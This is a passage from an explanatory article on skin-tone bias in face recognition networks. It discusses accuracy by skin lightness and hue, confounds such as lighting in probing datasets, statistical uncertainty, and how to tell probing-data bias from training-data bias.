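Even in the most closely matched set, about half of the gap remained. The reduction may also be partly due to the woman aging less between photographs, since those with almost identical lighting may have been taken closer together in time. Matching the pairs on the time between photographs as well would show how much this matters.

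### Lightness and hue

Thong and colleagues split ordinary photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild by lightness and hue, and tested three recognition networks on 1,000 pairs. They report the following accuracies:

| Network | Light | Dark | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.5% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| FaceNet | 94.6% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Dlib | 94.4% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 93.6% |

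All three did slightly better on light and on red skin, but the differences are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that both dimensions affect performance. None of the six gaps exceeds one standard error. For example, the percentages imply about 715 light pairs and 285 dark ones, so ArcFace's gap of 1.1 percentage points between them has a standard error of about 1.6.

Results for the combined groups are even less reliable. ArcFace was least accurate on dark, red skin (92.5%, or about 12 errors in 161 pairs) and most accurate on dark, yellow skin (96.8%, or about 4 errors in 124 pairs). This difference could easily arise by chance, and Dlib showed the opposite order.

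The same paper did change skin colour within a picture, but used the edited faces to test gender and smile classifiers. An image generator made the faces lighter, darker, redder or yellower. Amazon's gender classifier correctly classified 94.8% of the men before the edit, 90.7% after their skin became lighter and 97.7% after it became darker. Microsoft's smile classifier correctly classified 80.8% of the unsmiling faces before the edit and 69.8% after their skin became redder. These effects are much larger than those in the recognition test, but gender and smile classifiers can rely on skin colour in ways that a recognition network doesn't.

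Researchers could use such edits to test recognition more directly, by darkening or lightening one or both photographs in pairs of different people and recalculating the similarity. If the network uses skin tone as a cue, darkening one face in a pair with the same tone should lower their similarity, and giving two people of different tones the same tone should raise theirs. If dark skin causes false matches, darkening both faces by the same amount should raise their similarity more than lightening both does.

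The edits would need checking, because Thong and colleagues found that their generator sometimes altered the background or the direction of the eyes. They therefore compared each edited face with an unedited copy made by the same generator, and this comparison would also work for recognition.

### A unit that only seems to respond to dark skin

The same confounds can mislead a search for skin-tone units. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 photographs of dark-skinned people and 1,000 of light-skinned people, and finds a unit whose average response is 0.68 for the first group and 0.42 for the second. It looks like a dark-skin unit. But most of the dark-skinned people were photographed in dim light:

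| Exposure | Dark-skinned: photographs | Average response | Light-skinned: photographs | Average response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 700 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Normal | 300 | 0.40 | 800 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.68 | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Within each exposure level, the difference is 0.06. The other 0.20 arises because more of the pictures in the dark-skinned group are dim.

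The experimenter has to judge exposure from something other than the face, such as a grey background. Matching the groups on skin brightness would mean comparing dark-skinned people in bright light with light-skinned people in dim light, which could hide a unit that responds to skin tone.

The remaining 0.06 may not be real either. Suppose the dark-skinned photographs show only 20 people, while the light-skinned ones show 500, and that people of the same tone differ in their average response with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the difference is then roughly

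$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{20} + \frac{0.15^2}{500}} \approx 0.034$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.13. The unit might not respond to skin tone at all. With 500 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.009, and a difference of 0.06 would be clear. Even then, face shape would remain a possible confound.

### Bias in the probing data and bias in training

In this example, the bias is in the probing dataset. It gives the unit the wrong label but doesn't affect the network, so better photographs would correct the label without retraining. Bias in the training dataset, by contrast, changes what the units respond to, and a perfect probing dataset would only reveal those responses more accurately.

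In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) show how strong the effect of training can be. They trained one copy of a small network only on White faces and another only on Black faces. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each network accepted at a threshold allowing 1% false matches.

| Trained on | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| White faces | 79.2% | 34.3% |
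| Black faces | 28.9% | 84.3% |

The networks also seemed to rely on different regions of the face. The one trained on White faces relied more on the outline, and the one trained on Black faces relied more on the lips and the area above the eyes. A third copy, trained on equal numbers of White and Black faces, used all of these regions.

The training sets differed in more than race. The White faces came from laboratory photographs of 336 people with varied lighting and expressions, while the Black faces came from mugshots of more than 10,000 people. Each network may have done badly on the other's set partly because it hadn't been trained on that kind of picture. Nagpal and colleagues checked this with White faces from a third dataset, and the network trained on Black faces still scored about 22% lower than the network trained on White faces. That is good evidence that the faces themselves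 affect accuracy, but the difference in regions could still come from the lighting or the style of photography.

Such extreme training sets are also unusual. Nagpal and colleagues found that networks trained on millions of varied photographs generalised well across the two races but had trouble across age groups. The planted-bias experiments by Teotia and colleagues are also a reason for caution, because the number of eyeglasses units rose clearly only when the bias was total.

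An experimenter can tell the two kinds of bias apart by changing one dataset at a time. If the same unit gets a different label with a better-balanced probing dataset, the original probing data were at fault. To test for training bias, the experimenter keeps the probing dataset fixed and compares networks of the same design trained on different photographs. Individual units don't correspond from one network to another, so the comparison has to use a measure such as the number of skin-tone units or how strongly the best ones respond. It also needs several networks for each training set, because random starting weights alone will produce some differences.

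The training data and the probing dataset can share the same bias. If dark-skinned people appear mostly in dim pictures in the training data, a network may learn a unit that responds to either dark skin or dim light. If the probing dataset has the same flaw, the unit would seem to respond only to skin tone. Photographs of the same people in different light would show that it also responds to lighting, but separating the two in the network would require retraining on data in which skin tone and lighting vary independently.
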